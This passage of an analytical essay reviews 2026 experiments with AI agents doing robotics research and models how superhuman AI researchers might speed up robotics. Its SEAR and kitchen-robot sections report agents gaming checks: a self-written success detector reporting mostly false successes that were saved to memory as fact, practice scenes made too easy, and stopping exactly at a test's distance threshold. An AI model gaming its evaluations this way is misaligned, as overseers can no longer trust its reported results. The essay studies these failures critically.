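Xiao and colleagues tested three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. In Push-T, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position without grasping it. All three solved the task in simulation by writing control programs. Codex and Claude Code reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. The team attributes this to friction, the robot's behaviour and the block's movements varying between trials and between machines, so the agents could no longer rely on one result to predict the next.

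The team then encouraged the agents to combine several learning methods. The resulting policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting the end off a zip tie. However, the robot had eight tries at each. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time would get the same score:

1 − (1 − 0.44)^8 ≈ 0.99

ENPIRE's tries aren't independent, because each try after the first follows a failure the policy has observed. The success rate on the first try could therefore be above or below 44%. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is reasonable for inserting a pin, which survives missing the hole, but not for handling an egg, which a single mistake can break.

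The task is also narrower than its name suggests. For work that depends on contact, the reset routine takes the robot straight to the start of the hardest part, so it already holds the pin above the hole when the policy takes over. This concentrates practice on the hardest part, but the 99% doesn't cover the rest of the job. A new task needs its own scoring and reset programs, and more human feedback to build them. The paper's acknowledgments also list five people who operated the fleet.

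### Why eight robots were not eight times faster

| Task | One robot and agent | Eight robots and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

On Push-T, eight times as many robots made the research 2.5 times faster, and total robot time rose from 5 hours to 16. A standard way to describe such a result is to assume that a share s of the work can't be divided among the robots:

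time with n robots = time with one robot × (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

The Push-T times fit an s of about 31%. At that value, even an unlimited number of robots would need about 1.6 hours. Two measurements are too few to establish the pattern, and coordination could make a very large fleet slower than the formula predicts.

Robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. As the fleet grew, the agents spent more time summarising one another's work, and each robot was busy for a smaller share of the time. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. In this experiment, both the speed of the agents and the supply of robots limited progress, and faster agents would have got more research out of the same robots.

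### Experimenting in simulation first

Agents can also save robot time by doing most of their experiments in a simulator. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Amazon and two universities, in which an agent builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph. The agent invents tasks, looks for ones its control programs can't do, and improves the programs. It then gets five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in all. After each trial, it replays the attempt in the simulator and corrects the simulator where the two differ. It writes several possible repairs and tests them in simulation before choosing one for the next real trial.

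The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials: 10 of 10 at putting plates into a box, 8 of 10 at folding a towel and 8 of 10 at scanning and packing objects. The team's own version of ENPIRE succeeded in 3 of 30 trials after the same five practice trials. ENPIRE relies on hours of practice, so the comparison shows how much robot time simulation can save, but not which system is better when plenty of robots are available.

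The towel simulator was only a rough approximation, but this mattered less than it would for a policy trained directly in simulation, because the agent carried over strategies and known limits instead of exact movements. The agent still needed some real feedback. When the team used a second simulator as a stand-in for the real robot, the programs for scanning objects almost never worked at first, but improved sharply after a single trial and repair. A person also had to reset the scene between real trials, a task that ENPIRE's first stage automates.

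### When agents set their own tests

An agent that resets its own scenes can make its practice too easy. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models up to 12 hours per task to practise five tasks on a two-armed robot. The tasks included Push-T, stacking blocks and spelling a word with letters. The agents wrote control programs and had to learn to reset each task. An operator then set up new scenes to test the finished programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also took a second test, in which they controlled the robot live.

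| Model | Score with a finished program | Score when controlling the robot live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | – |

Astra's live score is impressive, but a typical live attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. Each figure comes from only one practice run per task.

Six practice runs ended early because the robot had succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of the six resulting programs then succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded in just four each. In Opus 5's practice at Push-T, 10 of 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes.

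Wang and colleagues also examined all 116 trials that ended in failure or partial success, and found that none was physically impossible. In three-quarters of them, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule the agent had set for itself, often after one bad result. For example, Fable 5.1 decided the arm could reach only 49 cm, but tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended that to 56 cm. The hardware was good enough in these scenes, although practice wore through the gripper pads.

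In another part of the project, agents trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 in simulation, using successful attempts by their own control programs as demonstrations. On the hardest group of tasks, the trained model succeeded in 94% of trials when it had at least 300 demonstrations and in 21% when it had fewer than 50. The team concludes that the number of demonstrations limited performance. But difficult tasks also produce fewer successful demonstrations, so part of the gap is probably due to task difficulty.

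Letting an agent decide what counts as success is even riskier. In one simulated run, Opus 5 wrote a success detector that later reported 699 successes, 91% of which were false. The robot stopped trying after most of these false reports, and the agent saved the detector's output in its memory as fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Keeping people in charge of the tests avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a one-person project in which agents could change everything about a simulated kitchen robot except its tests. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, and their main task was to get the robot to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. After 123 rounds of changes over several weeks, the robot had never done it.

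The agents made some real discoveries. When they learned that the jars were out of view, they found a planning model, fixed a bug in it and gave the robot the ability to look around. But the vision models could find shelves and couldn't identify the top one. The agents tried to make up for this by adding geometric rules, and that one skill grew to 33 adjustable thresholds and about 3,000 lines of code. They later installed models that might have been able to interpret the instruction, but the robot's programs never used them.

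Long tasks also produce little information about their later steps. The fridge task has about 15 steps. If each succeeded 80% of the time, only about 4% of attempts would reach the last one (0.8^14), so the agents would rarely get to practise or improve it. In Wang's project, almost all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first.

The tests were often wrong. One test counted the arm as having reached its target if it came within a certain distance, and the agents learned to stop exactly at that distance. People had to make about two repairs to the testing system for every change it accepted. Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck and that stronger ones would have added useless rules even faster. This is less convincing as a claim about AI in general, because the project barred the agents from repairing the tests. A more capable agent might be able to repair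 them without repeating Opus 5's mistake.

### Working with an unfamiliar robot

Researchers have to get a robot working with their own software before they can improve its policy. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude could help with this. In August 2025, eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into two teams and spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team took 181 minutes on the four programming tasks that both teams completed, while the other took 361.

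Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest connection method, and the organisers eventually gave the team a hint. By the end of the day, the team with Claude had a robot that could autonomously find the ball and move it around, but not bring it back.

In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks alone, apart from a researcher who connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. It finished in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the team that used Claude, although that was one team of beginners using the robot for the first time.

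Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People with some practice could fetch the ball using a hand-held controller, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically. So the robot was capable of the task, but Opus 4.7 lacked a way to notice the ball going off course and correct it. None of the tasks involved low-level motor control, such as training a policy to move the legs.

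Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* later used a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Engineers working with coding agents set a standard for each of five parts of the job. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat four of the standards in its best runs, but only three on average. It fell well short on the fifth part, which was to turn video of the office into a three-dimensional map. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the engineers' program did, but could not get from room to room because it mistook a wall for a doorway.

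### Which limits did the experiments run into?

| Experiment | What held it back | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Varying results on real robots; agents too slow to keep them busy | Testing and the agents' own speed |
| SimEX | Few real trials, with a manual reset after each | Testing |
| SEAR | Easy practice scenes, untested rules and few demonstrations | Testing and data |
| Wang's kitchen robot | Misunderstood instructions and faulty tests | Algorithms and testing |
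| Project Fetch | Poor control of a rolling ball | Algorithms |
| Project Pilot | An inaccurate map | Algorithms |

Hardware is missing from the last column partly because the teams chose tasks that their robots could physically do. The experiments therefore can't show how often hardware would be the limit in ordinary work. They were also too short to test the durability of anything except the gripper pads, which wore down.

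Testing appears most often, and more robots alone would not have helped where the practice scenes were too easy or the scores were wrong.

### Has any system improved its own way of improving?

Recursive self-improvement means that a system gets better at improving itself, so each round of progress could speed up the next. Han and colleagues use four levels to distinguish this from ordinary learning. A robot learning to grasp can illustrate them.

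| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during a task, then loses the change | It tightens its grip after a slip but starts the next task as before |
| L1 | The robot keeps a new ability | It drops fewer objects in later tasks |
| L2 | The system changes how it learns and uses the change in later training | It starts collecting more examples of slipping |
| L3 | A fair test shows that the new way of learning works better | From the same starting policy, the new method produces a better grasp than the old one |

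L3 requires comparing gains, not final scores. If J is performance on independent tests, the gain from a learning method is

G = J after learning − J before learning

Both methods must start with the same policy and the same budget of robot time, computing and human help. If the old method raises the success rate from 50% to 60% and the new one raises it from 50% to 70%, the new method's advantage is 10 percentage points. The new method must also improve the robot, because otherwise it could pass by making the robot worse more slowly than the old one does. Han and colleagues suggest one test in which both methods learn from identical data and another in which each collects its own, since a better method's advantage might come mainly from choosing better experiments.

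Most of the robot systems reach L1, meaning that they keep new abilities. The agents in *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), for example, turn experience on real robots into programs that run without them. Eureka and ENPIRE appear to reach L2, because they revise reward functions or training code and use the new versions in later rounds. The language model that proposes the revisions stays the same.

ENPIRE came closer to L3 when agents wrote down what they had learned from inserting pins and passed the notes to agents starting a new task, fitting a graphics card into a motherboard. The new agents achieved a high success rate. An L3 test would also have to show that they learned faster or better than identical agents without the notes.

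SEAR compares agents that worked for the same length of time with and without a library of skills and notes from earlier tasks. The library added 12 percentage points on average where a model scored between 30% and 80% without it, but only about one point where a model already scored above 80%. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's own library lowered its score from 47% to 42%, while one that Opus 5 had written raised it to 61%. The parts that carried over best were routines for grasping and moving, so the gains are better evidence that the agents retained abilities than that they improved how they learn.

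Han and colleagues do not name any robot system that has reached L3. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November 2026 survey, similarly finds that few systems change their own improvement process.

The clearest improvement in how agents do robotics research has come from outside these loops, when AI companies released better language models. In SimEX's simulated tests of scanning and packing, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82% with the same procedure and number of trials. This comparison is close to the one L3 requires, except that the robot system did not produce the better model.

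## How much faster would superhuman AI researchers make robotics?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

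Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. The group attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. METR's estimate is rough, and it would not be surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The group's outlook has also changed before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

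These forecasts are about work on computers. Robotics research also involves building and testing machines, so its pace would depend on how much of it is physical and how far AI could speed up that part.

### The fast case

In his essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls robotics "primarily an ML [machine learning] algorithms problem (rather than a hardware problem)". He argues that AI research needs no robots. Once AI can do that research, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers and might compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. The same systems could then work out how to train robots without an internet-sized dataset, for example by combining pretrained models with simulation and reinforcement learning. He therefore expects robots to cause a few years' delay at most.

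The claim that robot hardware is nearly solved is the weakest step in the argument, because robot hands still wear out quickly under realistic loads. Aschenbrenner is more cautious about the effect of extra researchers. He expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up AI progress only about tenfold, because experiments would still need computing power.

*AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes a similar allowance. In it, a company runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million people. Algorithmic progress becomes only about 50 times faster, because the company lacks the computing power for all the experiments.

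The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027. During 2028 the AI designs robots that are better and cheaper than existing ones, and factories are mass-producing them by the end of the year. That leaves about a year to invent, test and redesign the robots. The scenario describes no failed prototypes during that year, but it does include many people who help the AI by following its instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

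### The slower case

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks equipment shortages would limit even AI research more than such forecasts assume. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a podcast interview, he disputes the common argument that automating 90% of research would make it ten times faster, and automating 99% a hundred times faster. He says that in 2024 OpenAI was short of graphics processors, not researchers. He estimates that laboratories use their processors at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making discoveries, and that full automation could raise this to 90%, which would be a one-time gain of about 2.6 times. McGrew now runs an industrial startup, which gives him a reason to stress physical limits.

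Inference Magazine argues that the pace of algorithmic progress in AI research may not carry over to robotics, because robotics researchers need robots as well as processors. It adds that for robotics to advance very quickly, all hardware development would have to become "intelligence problems" that could be solved in simulation, without a prototype. A commenter on the article expects a more gradual process. People would at first have to build the factories and do the physical research, and each improvement in robots, energy and computing would speed up the next, until people were no longer needed.

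Steve Newman is also sceptical of forecasts that robots will quickly follow from AI progress. He points out that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that outsiders can try. His list of unsolved problems includes finding an object in a cluttered scene, changing plans when a bolt sticks, and recognising whether a nursing home resident's uneven step is normal or the start of a fall. He thinks controlling a robotic hand may be as hard as building one.

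These examples show that a lot of work remains, but it may not all be slow. AI researchers could do much of the work on vision and planning with computers and existing recordings. But however intelligent it was, a robot would have to watch or ask to find out how a particular resident usually walks.

Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, focuses on how quickly an AI can act on the world and learn from the result. Compiling a program can return detailed error messages within milliseconds, while ordering a protein from a laboratory takes far longer. Quinn also distinguishes an AI that could invent a technology on its first attempt from one that would need a lot of trial and error. For robotics, the number of physical attempts therefore matters as much as the time each one takes.

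### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself without any people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots, but they also consider mines, power stations and chip factories, so the forecasts don't directly predict the pace of robotics research.

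Lee's first precedent is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years earlier, they worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, maintenance and thin profits. This is better evidence of slow adoption than of slow research, although AI researchers could help make robots more reliable and easier to repair.

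Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. One reason may be that failures become rarer as the software improves. Engineers see 100 failures in 10,000 cases at 99%, but need a million cases to see as many at 99.99%. Better researchers could learn more from each failure and create variations of it in simulation, but someone would still have to discover or imagine the failure first.

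Cotra draws a different lesson from the same history. She thinks self-driving cars were held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and expects the same of humanoids. The two interpretations are compatible, because software can be the main problem and still take years to improve if the experience it needs comes from driving on real roads. The precedent also has limits, because human engineers did the work and because a car's mistakes can kill people, while a robot can practice folding towels and fail thousands of times safely.

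Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks restarting semiconductor factories might take decades if everyone in the industry disappeared, because textbooks don't record the settings that keep each machine working. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on such knowledge, or that a very capable AI could rediscover it by experimenting efficiently. Either way, the AI would need some physical experience, though perhaps much less than people did.

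### A later start, then faster growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, falls between the fast and slow cases. It predicts that automation of physical work will start later than automation of mental work and go more slowly at first, but could eventually become extremely fast. Physical tasks are more varied, and data about them is expensive to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years.

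In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. Forethought estimates that better instructions could make workers about twice as productive, better organisation could triple output, and more people moving into manual work could double it again. It rounds the combined gain to about tenfold. The estimate is for physical work in general, but some of the gains could apply to a robotics laboratory. AI could tell technicians how to assemble a prototype and make sure spare motors arrived before the old ones failed.

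Forethought also notes that some technologies may not accelerate until robots have begun to expand the physical economy, because until then researchers will lack the facilities for experiments. Robotics research could therefore start slowly and speed up as robots take over more of the laboratory work. *AI 2027* broadly endorses a related Forethought analysis, so the fast and middle views differ more about timing than about the process.

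### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose a robotics project takes 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and computer work and 50 days of work with real machines. If AI does the thinking and computer work 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the work with machines, the project takes 50.5 days, which is only about twice as fast.

More generally, let s be the share of research time that is physical. If AI makes the thinking a times faster and the physical work b times faster, then

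speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ a + s ÷ b)

With s at 0.5 and a at 100, the speed-up is about 2 if b is 1 and about 7.7 if b is 4. The speed-up can't exceed b ÷ s, however fast the thinking becomes. When b is 4, that limit is 8, so making the thinking another hundred times faster would only raise the speed-up from 7.7 to about 8. Doubling b to 8 would raise it to 14.8.

The argument McGrew rejects uses the same formula. If people do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes ten times faster. But this counts only people's tasks and leaves out the time that both people and AI spend waiting for equipment.

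### What would make physical work faster?

One way to raise b is to use more robots. But ENPIRE's eight robots made its block-pushing research only about 2.5 times faster than one robot would have, which is the speedup we would expect if 31% of the work could not be divided among them.

How much a superhuman AI would help depends on what made up the 31%. If it was all agents reading logs and writing code, a superhuman AI might do it 100 times faster, and the same eight robots would give a speed-up of about 11. If it was all trials that had to wait for earlier results, a faster AI wouldn't help, and the speed-up would stay at 2.5. The robots stood idle while their agents worked, so the agents' work made up at least part of the 31%.

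The result also may not apply to much larger fleets, which might spend a lot of time repeating one another's experiments, or to tasks that robots can't reset on their own.

Researchers can also run fewer experiments and choose them better. Aschenbrenner reports that colleagues at AI laboratories thought most projects could use 3 to 10 times less computing power by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. He also describes a supervisor who could often predict the results of an intern's proposed experiments and so rejected them. These are informal opinions about AI research. McGrew estimates a smaller gain of 2.6-fold.

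Robotics probably has similar waste. Toyota's team found an error in its data scaling only after 1,800 real trials, and a superhuman programmer might have caught it beforehand. But telling two good policies apart would still take hundreds of trials, even if the comparison were well chosen.

Better simulation can raise b by replacing real trials, as it did for the SimEX agents, which needed only five real trials per task. It should replace the most trials in tasks that simulators already model accurately, such as walking, and fewer in tasks that involve materials such as wet cloth.

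These gains would partly overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller than their product. If simulation has already eliminated the weak ideas, better judgement about which ideas to test on a robot will save less.

### Three possible worlds

The next table applies the formula to three imaginary worlds, each with a different main limit on robotics. The values of s and b are illustrative assumptions. The two values of a, taken from the fast case, are Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration of AI research and the 50-fold acceleration in *AI 2027*.

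| What limits robotics | Physical share, s | Gain in physical work, b | Speed-up if a is 10 | Speed-up if a is 50 | Speed-up if a is 50 and b doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.2 | 5 | 8.3 | 18 | 28 |
| Data | 0.7 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Hardware | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

If algorithms are the bottleneck, researchers spend most of their time designing and training policies, and use robots only for short tests that can run in parallel. If data is the bottleneck, they spend most of their time collecting recordings, but AI helps them choose more useful recordings and learn more from each. If hardware is the bottleneck, they spend most of their time building prototypes and testing them until they wear out, and better design halves the time this takes.

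The speed of AI thinking matters much more in the algorithms world than in the others. Raising a from 10 to 50 more than doubles the speed-up there, but adds only about 4% in the hardware world. So if hardware is the main limit, disagreements about how intelligent AI will become make little difference to the robotics forecast.

The data world is the easiest to change with money. A company that hired ten times as many people to make recordings could collect data about ten times faster, and a b of 10 would raise the speed-up to 13. That assumes the new recordings are as varied as the old ones. Hiring more people would do less in the hardware world, because each new design depends partly on how the last one failed.

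Suppose robotics needs another 20 years of research at the present human pace. If *a* = 50, that research would take about 13 months in the algorithms world, 3.6 years in the data world and 8 years in the hardware world. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years' delay therefore looks reasonable in the algorithms and data worlds, but not in the hardware world.

Estimates based on past progress are longer. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work. At that rate, halving what remains would take 34 years. The same speed-ups would cut this to about 2, 6 or 14 years.

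This baseline is crude because the past rate reflects growing research budgets and cheaper parts as well as better ideas. Recent progress may also be faster than the average. A robot that can do a task only under controlled conditions still needs a lot of research before it can do the task in an unfamiliar home.

### When fixed shares mislead

The formula assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other, but a laboratory can analyse yesterday's trials while its robots run today's. If the robots are already busy all day, faster thinking saves time only if it also leads to better choices of experiments, so the speed-up is lower than the formula predicts.

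The shares can also change once AI researchers can put much more thought into each experiment. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to do research differently, for instance by learning to predict the outcome of a large experiment from its first 1%. Roboticists could similarly stop unpromising trials early or design a test that answers several questions at once. This would make s smaller than in today's laboratories. But s would increase as robots become more reliable, because rare failures take longer to find.

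Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula that allows one input to replace another more or less easily:

speed-up = [(1 − s) × a^r + s × b^r]^(1 ÷ r)

Here r measures how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of physical work. When r is −1, this formula is the same as the earlier one. The table uses s = 0.5 and a = 100.

| Can thinking replace physical work? | Speed-up if b is 1 | Speed-up if b is 4 |
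|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (r = 1) | 50.5 | 52 |
| Fairly well (r close to 0) | 10 | 20 |
| Poorly (r = −1) | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Not at all (r extremely negative) | 1 | 4 |

The choice of r can therefore matter more than the choice of a. *AI 2027* in effect uses an r of 1 at one point. Better algorithms and more computing power had each contributed about half of AI progress, so when algorithms improve ten times faster and computing power grows as before, total progress in the scenario becomes about five times as fast. With an r of −1, it would be only 1.8 times as fast. Adding the contributions makes sense when either input can improve a model without the other, but it makes less sense for a new robot hand, which needs both a good design and a durability test.

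Nobody seems to have measured r for robotics research, but Aschenbrenner discusses one piece of indirect evidence from AI research. His friend James Bradbury doubts that more researchers would speed up progress so much, because tens of thousands of academics contribute little to the leading AI models. Bradbury's explanation is that they lack computing power, which would suggest a low r. Aschenbrenner replies that few of them worked on language models until recently, and that they don't know the methods companies keep secret.

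Aschenbrenner notes that automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 did not cause explosive growth, because people moved to the remaining 20%. He thinks AI research can avoid this limit because AI could automate all of it. Robotics research would avoid it less easily, because even if robots did every physical task in the laboratory, the AI would still have to wait for glue to set and gears to wear.

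A single share also leaves out changes over time. Suppose the remaining 20 years of research are ten years of mostly algorithmic work followed by ten of mostly hardware work. At the speed-ups in the table of three worlds, the first part would take about seven months and the second about four years. Robots would improve very quickly at first and then much more slowly, so anyone who extrapolated from the first few months would be far too optimistic.

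The opposite could happen if better robots helped with the research. If s is 0.5, a is 100 and b starts at 1, doubling b every year would produce about 28 years' worth of progress at today's pace in the first four years. Doubling b every six years would produce about nine and a half. Six years is how long the number of robots in the world last took to double, according to Forethought. The faster case is optimistic about how quickly factories can build robots, and also about how much extra robots speed up laboratory research, since ENPIRE's eight robots did not speed up its research eightfold.

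The formula also leaves out ways to avoid the research. If Steven Byrnes is right that a sufficiently capable AI could pilot existing robots after a few hours of practice, robots could become much more useful before anyone had developed a new training method or a better robotic hand.
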